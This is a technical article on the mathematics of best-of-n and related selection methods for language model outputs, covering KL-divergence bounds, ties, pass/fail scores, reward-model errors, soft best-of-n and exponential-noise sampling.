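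Rejection sampling does worse than best-of-n at equal divergence because it ignores the ranking above the threshold. It is as likely to return an answer that barely passes as a top answer with the same base probability. But it needs fewer draws for the same divergence, on average about n/e instead of n when n is large.

Gui and colleagues also trained models to imitate best-of-n, so that users would not have to wait for n draws. The density ratio formula determines how strongly the trained model should favor the best candidate over the worst. The log density ratios of these two candidates differ by (n − 1) × H(n−1) on average, where H is the harmonic number from the previous section, or 18.2 nats for eight candidates.

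Experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, tested this on dialogue and summarization tasks. Two standard preference-training methods, DPO and IPO, could reach similar win rates, but at those settings they changed other features of the text much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect these length changes. A near-optimal trade-off between win rate and KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is otherwise unchanged.

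### Average score instead of win rate

Reinforcement learning usually aims for a high average score, with a limit on the KL divergence. The distribution that achieves this weights each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength of selection. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it isn't obvious that it should come close to this distribution.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, study a simplified model that draws every token independently and scores a text by adding up its tokens' scores. They prove that, as texts get longer, the average score of best-of-n with e^Δ candidates approaches the highest achievable within a KL divergence of Δ nats from the base distribution. They also show that any method within this limit whose average score is within ε of the optimum has a KL divergence from the optimal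 distribution of at most a constant times ε. In an example with three possible tokens, texts of ten tokens and about three candidates, the average mix of tokens from best-of-n was already very close to the optimal mix.

Real language models don't draw tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with scores that add up over neighboring positions. In this version, the divergence per token between the two methods tends to zero, but the total for a long text could still be large.

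The same paper shows that, for a single output, the match is exact only when the score is a linear function of ln u, which means the distance below the maximum score follows an exponential distribution. This is because best-of-n weights outputs by e^((n−1) ln u), exactly as a KL-limited optimizer would if the score were ln u.

With other scores, the two methods can differ greatly. Suppose a thousandth of a model's answers score about 1,000 and the rest score between 0 and 1. Best-of-16 returns one of the rare answers 1.6% of the time and averages about 17. At the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the distribution with the highest average score returns them about 36% of the time and averages about 360. That makes the rare answers 360 times more likely than under the base model, whereas best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times more likely. The win rate hardly reflects this gap in average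 score, because a score of 1,000 beats a typical answer no more often than a score of 0.999 does.

Gui and colleagues defend the win rate on the grounds that developers often learn what people want only from comparisons between pairs of answers, which rank the answers without showing how much better one is than another. They accept that the win rate is the wrong criterion when scores have a real scale, because a big win should then count for more than a small one.

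### When the reward model makes mistakes

The results so far use the same score to select outputs and to evaluate them. Two papers reach conflicting conclusions about how well best-of-n works when the selection score comes from a flawed reward model.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures success by average true reward and the reward model's error by its mean squared error on the base model's outputs. Under these criteria, best-of-n is suboptimal because, with many candidates, it picks outputs that the reward model overrates. A more complicated method that limits the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution has a better guarantee.

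*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, from March 2026, changes how both success and the reward model's error are measured. It measures success by the true win rate, and error by how often the reward model ranks two base outputs in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only draw samples from the base model and score them.

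The proof relies on a max-divergence bound, namely that best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose the reward model misranks 1% of pairs of base answers. It then misranks at most n% of comparisons between a selected answer and a base answer. By the reward model's scores, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, so its true win rate is at least n/(n + 1) − n/100. This lower bound peaks at 81% with nine candidates and falls to 78% with 16 and 34% with 64. Drawing more candidates raises the first term but also increases the possible error, so n has to be tuned.

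The 2026 paper also proposes a variant that doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows. The system draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. For large N this is rejection sampling with an acceptance probability of 1/M. No output becomes more than about M times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however many candidates the system draws. With the same 1% error rate and M = 7, the guaranteed win rate approaches 86% as N grows.

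Rejection sampling has a higher win rate than best-of-n when the two are compared at equal max-divergence, although it had a lower one in the earlier table, which compared them at equal KL divergence. If no output may become more than M times as likely, the win rate is highest when the top 1/M of outputs become exactly M times as likely and the rest are never selected. With a limit of 16, rejection sampling wins 96.9% of the time as scored by the reward model, and best-of-16 wins 94.1%. Developers have reason to prefer best-of-n if they mainly want to preserve the base model's typical behavior, and rejection sampling if they are more worried about a reward model's rare mistakes.

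The 2025 and 2026 results are consistent, as the later paper acknowledges. When rewards are simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent criteria, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal. The results differ when some mistakes are much worse than others. The 2026 paper proves that a low rate of misordered pairs does not usefully limit the loss in average true reward. A reward model that overrates one rare, disastrous answer still orders almost every pair correctly, so the favorable result for best-of-n gives little reassurance about that answer.

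## Best-of-n when candidates tie or few outputs are possible

The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n is exact only if candidates never tie. No language model strictly meets this condition, because it can generate the same text more than once. Such repeats are too rare to matter for long answers, but the formula can be badly wrong for short answers and coarse scores.

Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a score that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n increases, the selected distribution approaches one that always returns 1, whose KL divergence from the base distribution is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The true divergence is 0.46 nats for 4 candidates and is very close to that limit by 16. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates, 5.91 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. It remains a valid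 upper bound, but its gap from the true divergence grows without limit as n increases.

### Where the extra divergence comes from

Suppose the system breaks ties by giving every candidate a random number. No two candidates are then equal, so the formula is exact for the output and its random number together, though the user sees only the output.

By the chain rule, the formula therefore exceeds the true divergence by the part that belongs to the lottery number:

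ln n − (n − 1)/n = KL(P‖q) + (average divergence of the winner's lottery number from a fresh one, given the output).

In the coin example with 16 candidates, about eight are 1s, and the 1 with the highest lottery number wins. Choosing among those identical 1s accounts for 1.14 of the formula's 1.84 nats but doesn't change what the user receives.

### Pass/fail scores

Beirami and colleagues assume that no two outputs have the same score. This excludes pass/fail tests, which are a very common way to score outputs.

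Let p be the chance that one draw passes. The system draws n candidates and returns a random passing one, or a random failing one if none passes. The chance that the returned output passes is s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Since the system ignores content when it breaks ties, all passing outputs keep their relative odds, and so do all failing ones. The density ratio is s/p for every passing output and (1 − s)/(1 − p) for every failing one, so

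KL(P‖q) = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)].

This is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and p. *SPOT* (2026) applies the same reduction to a training method that reweights a teacher model's options by whether a trial continuation of each passes a check. There too, all of the divergence comes from moving probability between the passing and failing groups.

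For p = 0.1, the two-coin expression gives these values.

| Candidates n | Chance that the returned output passes | True KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 81% | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97% | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 2.29 | 3.17 |
| 256 | over 99.99% | 2.30 | 4.55 |

When the system makes few draws, most batches contain no passing output, and it returns a random failure. As the number of draws grows, the system almost always finds a pass, and when several candidates pass, it doesn't matter which one it picks. The true divergence therefore levels off at ln(1/p), the value for rejection sampling, and further draws use more compute without adding divergence.

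The formula is also very loose when passes are rare. If one output in 10,000 passes, best-of-16 moves the distribution by 0.003 nats, about 1/600 of the formula's 1.84. When np is well below 1, the true divergence is roughly np times the formula.

Best-of-n also moves outputs little on very easy prompts, because most of their outputs already pass. In the earlier mix of prompts, best-of-16 gives a divergence of 0.11 nats on the half with a pass rate of 0.9 and 0.27 on the half with a pass rate of 0.01, for an average of 0.19. The divergence peaks at 1.50 nats, when p ≈ 0.15. A developer who uses best-of-16 with a pass/fail test can therefore quote a bound of 1.50 nats instead of 1.84 without knowing p for any prompt.

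Measuring p is also easier here than with unlimited retrying, where 100 failures in 100 draws gave an infinite estimate of the divergence. For best-of-16, the same result means that p is probably below 3%, so the divergence is probably below about 0.7 nats.

No other method can reach the same pass rate as best-of-n with less KL divergence from the base distribution. *Mining or Synthesis?* gives a lower bound equal to the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the new pass rate and one with the base rate, and best-of-n meets this bound exactly. For example, best-of-22 raises a pass rate from 10% to 90% with a divergence of 1.76 nats, the minimum possible.

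These results depend on how the system breaks ties. Returning the first candidate that passes is as good as choosing randomly among those that pass, and it lets the system stop early, so the average number of draws falls to s/p, or about 8 instead of 16 for p = 0.1. But if the system returns the shortest passing program, length becomes part of the score. Few candidates then tie, and with 256 draws the divergence can rise from 2.30 nats toward 4.55. A developer unsure how often candidates tie can use an entropy bound from *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), which is lower when candidates tie.

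### How large the gap can get

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence from both sides, again for outputs with distinct scores.

Their upper bound on the gap is 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two draws from the base model are identical. A batch of n candidates contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs in a batch. If batches contain 0.001 identical pairs on average, the formula is at most 0.004 nats too high.

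The gap can be small even when this bound is large. With 1,000 equally likely outputs and 16 candidates, the bound is 0.48 nats, while the actual gap is about 0.00001. Two identical candidates matter little unless they rank near the top, and even then the formula is off only by the effect of choosing between them.

The lower bound depends on ε, the base probability of the highest-scoring output. When n is much larger than 1/ε, a batch contains about nε copies of that output. The formula assumes these copies are distinct and includes the divergence from picking the best of them, so the gap grows like ln(nε). In the pass/fail table, all passing outputs tie for the top score, so ε is their combined base probability, 0.1. With 256 candidates, about 26 pass. The best-of-n formula for 26 distinct candidates gives about 2.3 nats, close to the gap of 2.25 between the last two columns.

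Ties also reduce the win rate, which is n/(n + 1) without them. Beirami and colleagues show that the reduction is at most (n − 1)/2 times the chance that two base draws are identical. With many candidates, the reduction is at least about ε/2, because the best output can only tie when the base draw is the same output. In the coin example, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

They also conjecture that best-of-n with ties never has a higher win rate than the tie-free curve allows at the same divergence. A small example contradicts this. If ten outputs are equally likely, best-of-2 has a win rate of exactly 66.5% and a KL divergence of 0.18932 nats, but the conjecture implies that this win rate requires at least 0.18942 nats. Any such advantage is small, since the optimum that Gui and colleagues derived applies to every distribution and is at most about one percentage point above the tie-free curve.

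Best-of-n also stays close to the distribution with the highest average score for its divergence from the base when the number of outputs is finite. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* starts from a continuous case in which the two distributions are identical, then replaces it with d equally likely outputs. For n of at least 4, the divergence between the two distributions becomes about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is less than 0.00002 nats with 100 outputs and ten candidates.

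### Estimating the true divergence

A system can only return an output it drew, so the probability of returning y is at most the probability of drawing it at least once, 1 − (1 − q(y))ⁿ. From here on, ε is the base probability of the returned output. Beirami and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the KL divergence by averaging ln{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε} over returned outputs. This bound levels off when the same outputs keep recurring, as it should, but when every output is rare it is close to ln n, which is almost one nat above the true divergence.

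Their proposed estimator corrects this:

D(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] ln{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}.

The calculation needs only n and q(y). It assumes that the returned output is the best one possible and that there are no ties among the outputs ranked below it. D(ε) is almost equal to the usual formula for a very rare output, and close to ln(1/ε) for one that appears many times in a typical batch.

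Beirami and colleagues prove that D(ε) never exceeds the usual formula. They also prove that D(ε) is an upper bound on the true divergence if ε is always the probability of the highest-scoring output, which a developer rarely knows. If ε is instead the probability of the returned output, they only conjecture that the average of D(ε) is an upper bound. There appears to be no published proof, but a short argument shows that the conjecture is true.

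Each output y covers a range of quantiles from a to b, where b − a = ε, and its lottery number determines a point u in that range. For a fresh copy of y, u is uniform over the range, while for a winning copy its density is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹. Let K be the divergence of the winning copy's distribution from the fresh copy's. By the chain-rule identity above, the usual formula exceeds the true divergence by the average of K over returned outputs.

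K depends only on the ratio a/b, because rescaling the range changes both distributions in the same way. K falls as a/b rises, because uⁿ⁻¹ is then flatter across the range. Since b is at most 1, a/b = 1 − ε/b is at most 1 − ε, the ratio for an output of the same probability at the top of the ranking. K is therefore at least as large as it would be there. D(ε) equals the usual formula minus the top-of-ranking value of K times 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most 1. The estimator therefore subtracts, on average, at most the true gap, so its average is at least the true divergence.

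The guarantee applies only to the estimator's average over runs. In the three-answer example from the first section, with 16 candidates, the estimator gives 1.76 nats when the best answer wins (81% of runs) and 0.51 when the middle answer wins (19%). Its average is 1.53, while the true value is 1.49 and the formula gives 1.84.

The estimator accounts for repeated outputs but not for different outputs with the same score. Suppose 256 candidate programs are all different and about 26 of them pass the tests. Because each program has a tiny base probability, the estimator gives roughly 4.55 nats. The true divergence is 2.30 nats, so the two-coin calculation is the better choice here.

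### Experiments

Beirami and colleagues first tested the estimator on models with 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs. The true divergence levels off when the number of candidates roughly matches the number of possible outputs, and the estimator follows it closely. The formula is accurate only until about that point. With 1,000 possible outputs, the formula gives 5.91 nats for 1,000 candidates, where the true value is 5.87, and 8.21 nats for 10,000 candidates, where the true value is 6.91.

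Next they tried a model with five outputs, in which the best has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four split the remaining probability equally. Direct calculation gives the following values.

| Candidates | True KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 5.67 | 8.21 |
| 100,000 | 9.21 | 10.51 |

The divergence stays near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while the system keeps returning the best of the four common outputs. It rises steeply once batches are large enough to contain the rare one. A developer who sees the divergence level off therefore can't assume it will stay there, because a larger batch may contain a better output. In a similar test with 200 outputs, the three best had probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the divergence leveled off and rose again as batches became large enough to include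 each one.

Rare outputs also make the estimator noisy. With 1,000 candidates in the five-output model, about one run in ten finds the rare output and gives an estimate of 5.91 nats, while the other runs give 1.39. The average, 1.82, is almost exactly right, but someone who did only a few runs could easily miss the rare output.

The test on a real language model used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, with four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The prompts included "What is the capital of France?" and a request for three tips for staying healthy. Each answer's score was Gemma's own probability for that answer. On two prompts whose answers varied little, including the one about France, the formula was loose even at around 20 candidates. The estimator was much lower than the formula and very close to the proved upper bound based on the highest-scoring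 output.

Suppose a model gives the same one-sentence answer 90% of the time and that this answer scores highest. The divergence then cannot exceed ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, however many candidates the system draws. The formula gives 2.05 nats for 20 candidates.

Beirami and colleagues describe the four prompts as cherry-picked, so the results do not show how often the formula is this loose in practice. Their score also tends to produce a large gap, because it ranks the model's most common answer first. They saw similar trends with a score that rewards short answers. When a learned reward model scores long replies, the same text should rarely appear twice, so the usual formula should be nearly exact.

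## Any other way of picking one of N samples

Many systems choose among candidates without ranking them by a score. A user picks the reply she likes from a list of four, a program takes a majority vote among 15 solutions, or a second model reads all the candidates together and chooses one. These methods usually have no formula for P(y), but the limit ln n − (n − 1)/n applies to all of them because they can only return one of the samples drawn.

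### Counting the draws

The limit on how often a system can return a single output, 1 − (1 − q(y))ⁿ, also works for any set of outputs A, such as all replies that reveal a password. If q(A) is the chance that one draw from the base distribution falls in A, then for any rule,

P(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − q(A))ⁿ ≤ n·q(A).

If 1% of a model's replies are harmful, a system that draws 16 candidates and returns one of them will return a harmful reply at most 14.9% of the time, even if an attacker chooses which one. The simpler limit n·q(A), the number of candidates times the base rate of harmful replies, gives 16%. The two limits are almost equal when harmful replies are rare. If 10% of replies are harmful, the tighter limit is 81%, while the simpler one is 160% and rules nothing out, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

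When A is a single output, the inequality bounds its density ratio by n, so the max-divergence of any rule is at most ln n. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove this differently. The chance that any given candidate is in A and gets chosen is at most q(A), so summing over the n candidates bounds the chance that the chosen output is in A by n·q(A). Their proof doesn't assume independence, so it also covers dependent candidates as long as each one, taken alone, follows the base distribution. Tree search needs a more careful count because its candidates share their beginnings.

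P(A) also has a lower limit of q(A)ⁿ, because all n candidates are in A with that probability and the system has to return one of them. So no selection rule can completely remove an output that the base model produces.

As before, these limits do not apply if a model edits the candidates or merges them into a new answer.

### Why best-of-n is the extreme case

The counting bound also limits the KL divergence. Sort all outputs by density ratio, from highest to lowest, and let ρ(s) be the ratio at position s, where s is the share of base probability that comes earlier in the order. The area under ρ from 0 to t is then the selected probability of the first t of the base distribution, and the counting bound limits it:

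∫₀ᵗ ρ(s) ds ≤ 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds, where g(s) = n(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹.

An output with a large base probability covers a range of positions, and ρ is constant across that range. The inequality holds at both ends of the range, and it holds in between because the left side is linear there and the right side is concave.

The function g is the density ratio of best-of-n without ties, with outputs ordered from best to worst. Both ρ and g have a total area of 1, so g majorizes ρ, meaning that no rule can concentrate more probability at the front of its own order than best-of-n does.

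The remaining step uses the fact that x ln x is a convex function, so its graph lies above each of its tangent lines. The tangent at ρ gives, at every position,

g ln g ≥ ρ ln ρ + (1 + ln ρ)(g − ρ).

Now integrate from 0 to 1. The left side becomes the divergence of tie-free best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the first term on the right becomes KL(P‖q). The last term cannot be negative. Its factor g − ρ integrates to zero overall, but its running total is never below zero, so any negative stretch comes after enough positive area to cover it. The weight 1 + ln ρ falls along the order, so the positive part gets the larger weights. Therefore, for every rule,

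KL(P‖q) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n without ties reaches this limit, so no other way of choosing among n candidates moves outputs further from the base in KL divergence. The proof uses only the fact that x ln x is convex. Replacing x ln x with other convex functions gives the corresponding limits for reversed KL, chi-squared, total variation, Hellinger and Rényi divergence of orders above 1, so Mroueh's values for best-of-n are upper limits for every rule. For example, the 89% limit on the accuracy of telling best-of-16 answers from base answers holds for any procedure that chooses among 16 candidates.

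Many rules stay far below the limit. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the system draws 15 solutions and returns a random one from the majority, accuracy rises to 79%. As with pass/fail scores, solutions with the same answer keep their relative odds, so the divergence equals that between a coin with a 79% chance of heads and one with a 60% chance, which is 0.08 nats. The general limit for 15 candidates is 1.77 nats.

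### When the system decides how many to draw

Some systems keep drawing until a candidate looks good enough or until several candidates agree. Let T be the number of draws, which now varies from run to run, and suppose that the decision to draw again depends only on the candidates already seen. The system returns something from A only if it drew something from A, so P(A) is at most the expected number of draws that fall in A. If the system makes a jth draw, that draw falls in A with probability q(A), because the decision to make it came first. Adding up over all j gives

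P(A) ≤ q(A) × [Pr(T ≥ 1) + Pr(T ≥ 2) + …] = E[T]·q(A).

Therefore, no output can become more than E[T] times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and the max-divergence is at most ln E[T]. This holds even if the system returns an earlier candidate.

Rejection sampling reaches the limit exactly, since 1/p is both its average number of draws and its density ratio for passing outputs. This also holds when the number of attempts is capped. In the earlier example with p = 0.1 and at most five attempts, the average number of attempts is 4.1, and passing answers became 4.1 times as likely. A best-of-16 system that returns the first passing candidate makes about 8.1 draws on average at p = 0.1, so its max-divergence is at most ln 8.1, or 2.10 nats, instead of ln 16, or 2.77.

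The reduction of almost one nat in the KL divergence bound disappears when the system chooses when to stop drawing. The KL divergence is at most 1.84 nats with exactly 16 draws, but it can be 2.77 nats with 16 draws on average, as in rejection sampling with p = 1/16.

The condition on stopping matters for anyone who reads T from a log. Suppose a system draws 1,000 candidates, returns the best, and records only the winner's position in the list. The average position is 500.5, but selection makes the top outputs almost 1,000 times as likely as they are under the base distribution. T therefore has to count every candidate that could have affected the choice.

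A developer may know only the average number of draws across all prompts. The logarithm of that average is still an upper limit on the average KL divergence, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. In the earlier mix of prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01, retrying takes 50.6 draws on average, which gives a limit of 3.92 nats. The true average KL divergence is 2.36 nats.

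This shortcut doesn't work for rare harmful outputs. Retrying makes passing outputs 100 times as likely on the hard prompts in that mix. If all the harmful outputs that pass the test occur on hard prompts, they become 100 times as common overall, about twice the factor of 50.6 estimated from the average number of draws.

### Using the randomness of the choice

A rule that chooses partly at random selects less strongly than one that always takes the top candidate. For a given batch of n candidates, let λᵢ be the probability that the rule returns candidate i. The entropy of these selection weights is H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, which is zero when one candidate is certain to be chosen and ln n when all are equally likely.

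To turn entropy into a bound, Phan and colleagues compare two procedures that draw the same kind of batch. One chooses a candidate using the weights, and the other chooses uniformly at random, which amounts to a plain draw from the base. The divergence between the two, for the whole batch together with the choice, is the average of Σ λᵢ ln(nλᵢ), or ln n minus the average entropy. Throwing away everything except the chosen candidate cannot increase the divergence, by the data-processing inequality. So

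KL(P‖q) ≤ ln n − (average entropy of the selection weights).

Phan and colleagues state the result for one family of weights, but the argument works for any rule. It requires only the weights, which the system has to compute anyway to choose at random. P(y) and q(y) are not needed.

If a rule always has a clear winner, the entropy is zero and the bound is ln n, which is looser than the general limit. The bound is useful when candidates tie for the top score and the system picks among them at random. If m candidates tie, the entropy is ln m and the batch contributes ln(n/m), which a developer can average over a log of batches. For a pass/fail test with p = 0.1, the results are as follows.

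| Candidates n | True KL divergence | Entropy bound | Limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 4.55 |

With 256 candidates, the entropy bound is almost exact even if all the programs differ in text. In that case, the estimator of Beirami and colleagues gave about 4.55 nats.

A system that returns the first passing candidate has weights with zero entropy whenever a candidate passes. But its outputs have the same distribution as if it broke ties at random, so the bound in the table applies to it too.

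By the chain rule, the entropy bound exceeds the true divergence by the part that comes from the rejected candidates. If only one sample in a batch of four passes and it is chosen, the other three must have failed, which makes them unusual compared with fresh draws. The entropy bound includes this difference, even though users never see the rejected candidates.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n returns candidate i with probability proportional to e^(βrᵢ), where rᵢ is the candidate's score and β sets the strength of selection. With β = 0 it picks uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The aim is to limit the damage when the reward model overrates a candidate.

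Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 5. Their chances of selection are 68%, 25%, 6% and 2%. The entropy is 0.85 nats, so this batch contributes ln 4 − 0.85, or 0.54 nats, to the entropy bound.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* derives these weights by maximizing the average score plus 1/β times the entropy, so no other rule with the same entropy bound has a higher average score.

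As n grows with β fixed, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches the KL-limited optimum described earlier, known as the tilted distribution, which weights each output by e^(βr). Phan and colleagues prove that, for any n, soft best-of-n is never further from the base than the tilted distribution is.

Their proof compares density ratios. If w is an output's ratio under the ideal, its ratio under soft best-of-n is

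h(w) = n × the average of w/(w + W₂ + … + Wₙ),

where W₂ to Wₙ are the ideal ratios of the other candidates. As w rises, h(w) rises too, but h(w)/w falls. The two ratios are therefore equal at a single value c. For outputs with w below c, h(w) lies between w and c, and for those with w above c, it lies between c and w. So soft best-of-n pulls every density ratio toward c while their average under the base remains 1. Pulling values together in this way lowers the average of any convex function, including x ln x, whose average is the KL divergence.

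This result gives a simple limit for scores between 0 and 1. Phan and colleagues also show that the divergence of the ideal grows with β at a rate of β times the variance of the score. The variance is at most 1/4 for scores in this range, so integrating gives an upper bound of β²/8 on the divergence. With β = 1, soft best-of-n therefore stays within 0.125 nats of the base, regardless of the number of candidates or the reward model.

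*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* has an earlier bound for scores between 0 and 1:

KL(P‖q) ≤ ln[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))].

The bound comes from the most uneven batch possible, where one candidate scores 1 and the rest score 0. The top candidate's weight is then 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)), the largest any weight can be. The same reasoning limits every density ratio, so the bound also holds for max-divergence, unlike the tilted-distribution result. For KL divergence, it is exact at β = 0 but often loose at other values. As β grows, it approaches ln n, which is looser than ln n − (n − 1)/n, as noted in the paper. As n grows, it approaches β.

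The next table compares the three limits for β = 5 when base scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Candidates n | Limit for any rule | Smoothing Lens bound | Divergence of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.68 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.81 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.86 | 0.65 |

All three columns are valid upper limits, so a developer can use the smallest in each row. But the last column requires knowing how scores are distributed under the base model, which the entropy estimate helps with.

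### How well the entropy estimate works

Phan and colleagues prove that the average of the entropy bound exceeds the divergence of the ideal by less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any number of candidates and even for scores with no upper limit. Their proof also gives a slightly tighter result: for n candidates, the excess is at most ln[2n/(n + 1)], which is 0.29 nats for two candidates and 0.63 for 16.

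The proof again splits the divergence of the whole batch, but this time it starts with the rejected candidates. Their distribution diverges from that of fresh draws by at most ln[2n/(n + 1)]. Given the rejected candidates, the returned candidate adds at most the divergence of the ideal, by the same pulling-together argument.

The excess does occur, but it seems to be smaller than the theorem allows. In one example with eight outcomes and six candidates, the average estimate reached 0.603 nats, compared with an ideal of 0.559. A search for bad cases found an excess of at most 0.142 nats, and a million random pairs of distributions on 256 outcomes produced nothing substantially larger. Phan and colleagues suggest that the best possible constant may be near 0.15.

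Their main experiment on soft best-of-n also used eight possible outputs, few enough to compute the true divergence exactly. They kept the base distribution fixed and tried four ways of assigning scores between 0 and 1, ranging from common outputs scoring highest to rare outputs scoring highest. The true divergence was much larger when rare outputs scored highest. The entropy estimate, averaged over 50,000 batches, was close to the true divergence in every case. The Smoothing Lens bound was the same for all four assignments because it depends only on n, β and the range of scores.

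A simpler case shows how much the assignment can matter. Let β be 12, the largest value in their comparison, and let every output score either 0 or 1. The ideal is 0.69 nats from the base if half of the base model's outputs score 1, and 6.83 nats away if one in a thousand does. The Smoothing Lens bound approaches 12 nats in both cases as n grows.

In practice, far fewer than 50,000 batches are enough. In tests on distributions with 1,000 outcomes, Phan and colleagues found that averaging 16 batches usually gave a reliable upper bound, and that averaging 64 came very close to the true average. In one test with 64 candidates per batch, the true divergence was 1.895 nats, the average entropy estimate was 1.969 and the ideal was 1.994.

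They also estimate the KL divergence from below. They place a returned output among fresh draws from the base and record the probability that the rule would choose it again. Multiplying that probability by n gives an unbiased estimate of the output's density ratio. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so averaging the logarithms over many returned outputs gives a lower bound on the KL divergence. This lower bound requires extra draws and was much noisier than the upper bound for the same compute.

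### How many draws a target requires

The bounds so far take a fixed number of draws and limit how far the outputs can move. Block and Polyanskiy instead take a fixed target distribution and ask how many draws from the base a system needs before some selection rule can bring the output distribution within total variation distance ε of the target.

The counting bound sets a minimum number of draws, because selecting one of n draws can multiply an output's base probability by at most n. Suppose the base model writes a proof in verse once in 1,000 attempts, and the target distribution raises that share to half but changes nothing else. With 16 draws, at most 1.6% of outputs can be in verse. Coming within 0.01 of the target requires a verse share of 49%, which takes at least 674 draws. A system with no fixed limit on draws can match the target exactly by rejection sampling, which takes 500 draws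 on average because the largest density ratio is 500.

This target is only 2.76 nats from the base, about the same as best-of-42. A procedure with few draws always has a small KL divergence, but the converse is false. KL divergence is an average log ratio, so it can be small for a target that requires many draws because a large part of its probability is on outputs with very high ratios.

If the density ratio never exceeds M, rejection sampling comes within ε of the target with about M ln(1/ε) draws. If a developer knows only that the KL divergence is K, Block and Polyanskiy show that a number of draws exponential in K/ε is enough. Their method ignores the part of the target where the density ratio is very high and applies rejection sampling to the rest. They also prove that no selection rule does substantially better in the worst case, so some targets need exponentially many draws.

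These results assume that the system can compute the target's density ratio for each candidate. With a reward model, it can usually compute only e^(βr), without the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to 1. Block and Shetty (2026) show in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* that about M ln(1/ε) draws are still enough for sampling, where M is now a level that the density ratio exceeds with probability only about ε under the target. Estimating the missing constant to within a relative error of ε is harder and can take on the order of 1/ε² draws, even when no density ratio exceeds 4. A system can therefore sample accurately from a tilted distribution without being able to compute precisely how likely any output is under it.

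### Exponential noise

Soft best-of-n approaches its ideal slowly, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It is equivalent to adding a Gumbel random number to each candidate's βr and returning the candidate with the highest total. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) approaches the ideal faster by using exponential random numbers instead, which exceed x with probability e^(−x).

Let r_max be the highest possible score. A candidate's total exceeds β·r_max with probability e^(−β(r_max − r)), which is the acceptance probability that rejection sampling uses to produce the tilted distribution. If any candidate crosses this threshold, the output is an exact sample from the tilted distribution. Choosing among several crossing candidates doesn't bias the output, because the amount by which an exponential variable overshoots a threshold is independent of how far away the threshold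 was. The output comes from some other distribution only when no candidate crosses. If a single candidate fails to cross with probability f, all n candidates fail with probability fⁿ, so the error shrinks exponentially in n.

Liu and colleagues compare ExpBoN with soft best-of-n on a model with three outputs, with base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. With β = 2, f is 0.746, so ten candidates give an exact sample 95% of the time. The KL divergence of the ideal from the method's output is 0.0004 nats for ExpBoN and 0.006 for soft best-of-n. Measured from the lowest score, the average score falls 4% short of the ideal with ExpBoN and 17% short with soft best-of-n.

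Liu and colleagues bound ExpBoN's KL divergence from the base by the smaller of ln n and (βΔ)²/2, where Δ is the highest score minus the lowest. ExpBoN also returns one of its n candidates, so ln n can be replaced by ln n − (n − 1)/n. With ten candidates in this example, (βΔ)²/2 is 1.29 nats and ln n − (n − 1)/n is 1.40 nats, while the ideal is only 0.14 nats from the base.

Because any crossing candidate will do, ExpBoN can also stop early and return the first one without changing the output distribution. In the three-output example, this reduces the average number of draws from 10 to 3.7. By the E[T] bound, no output can therefore be more than 3.7 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the highest-scoring output reaches this limit exactly.

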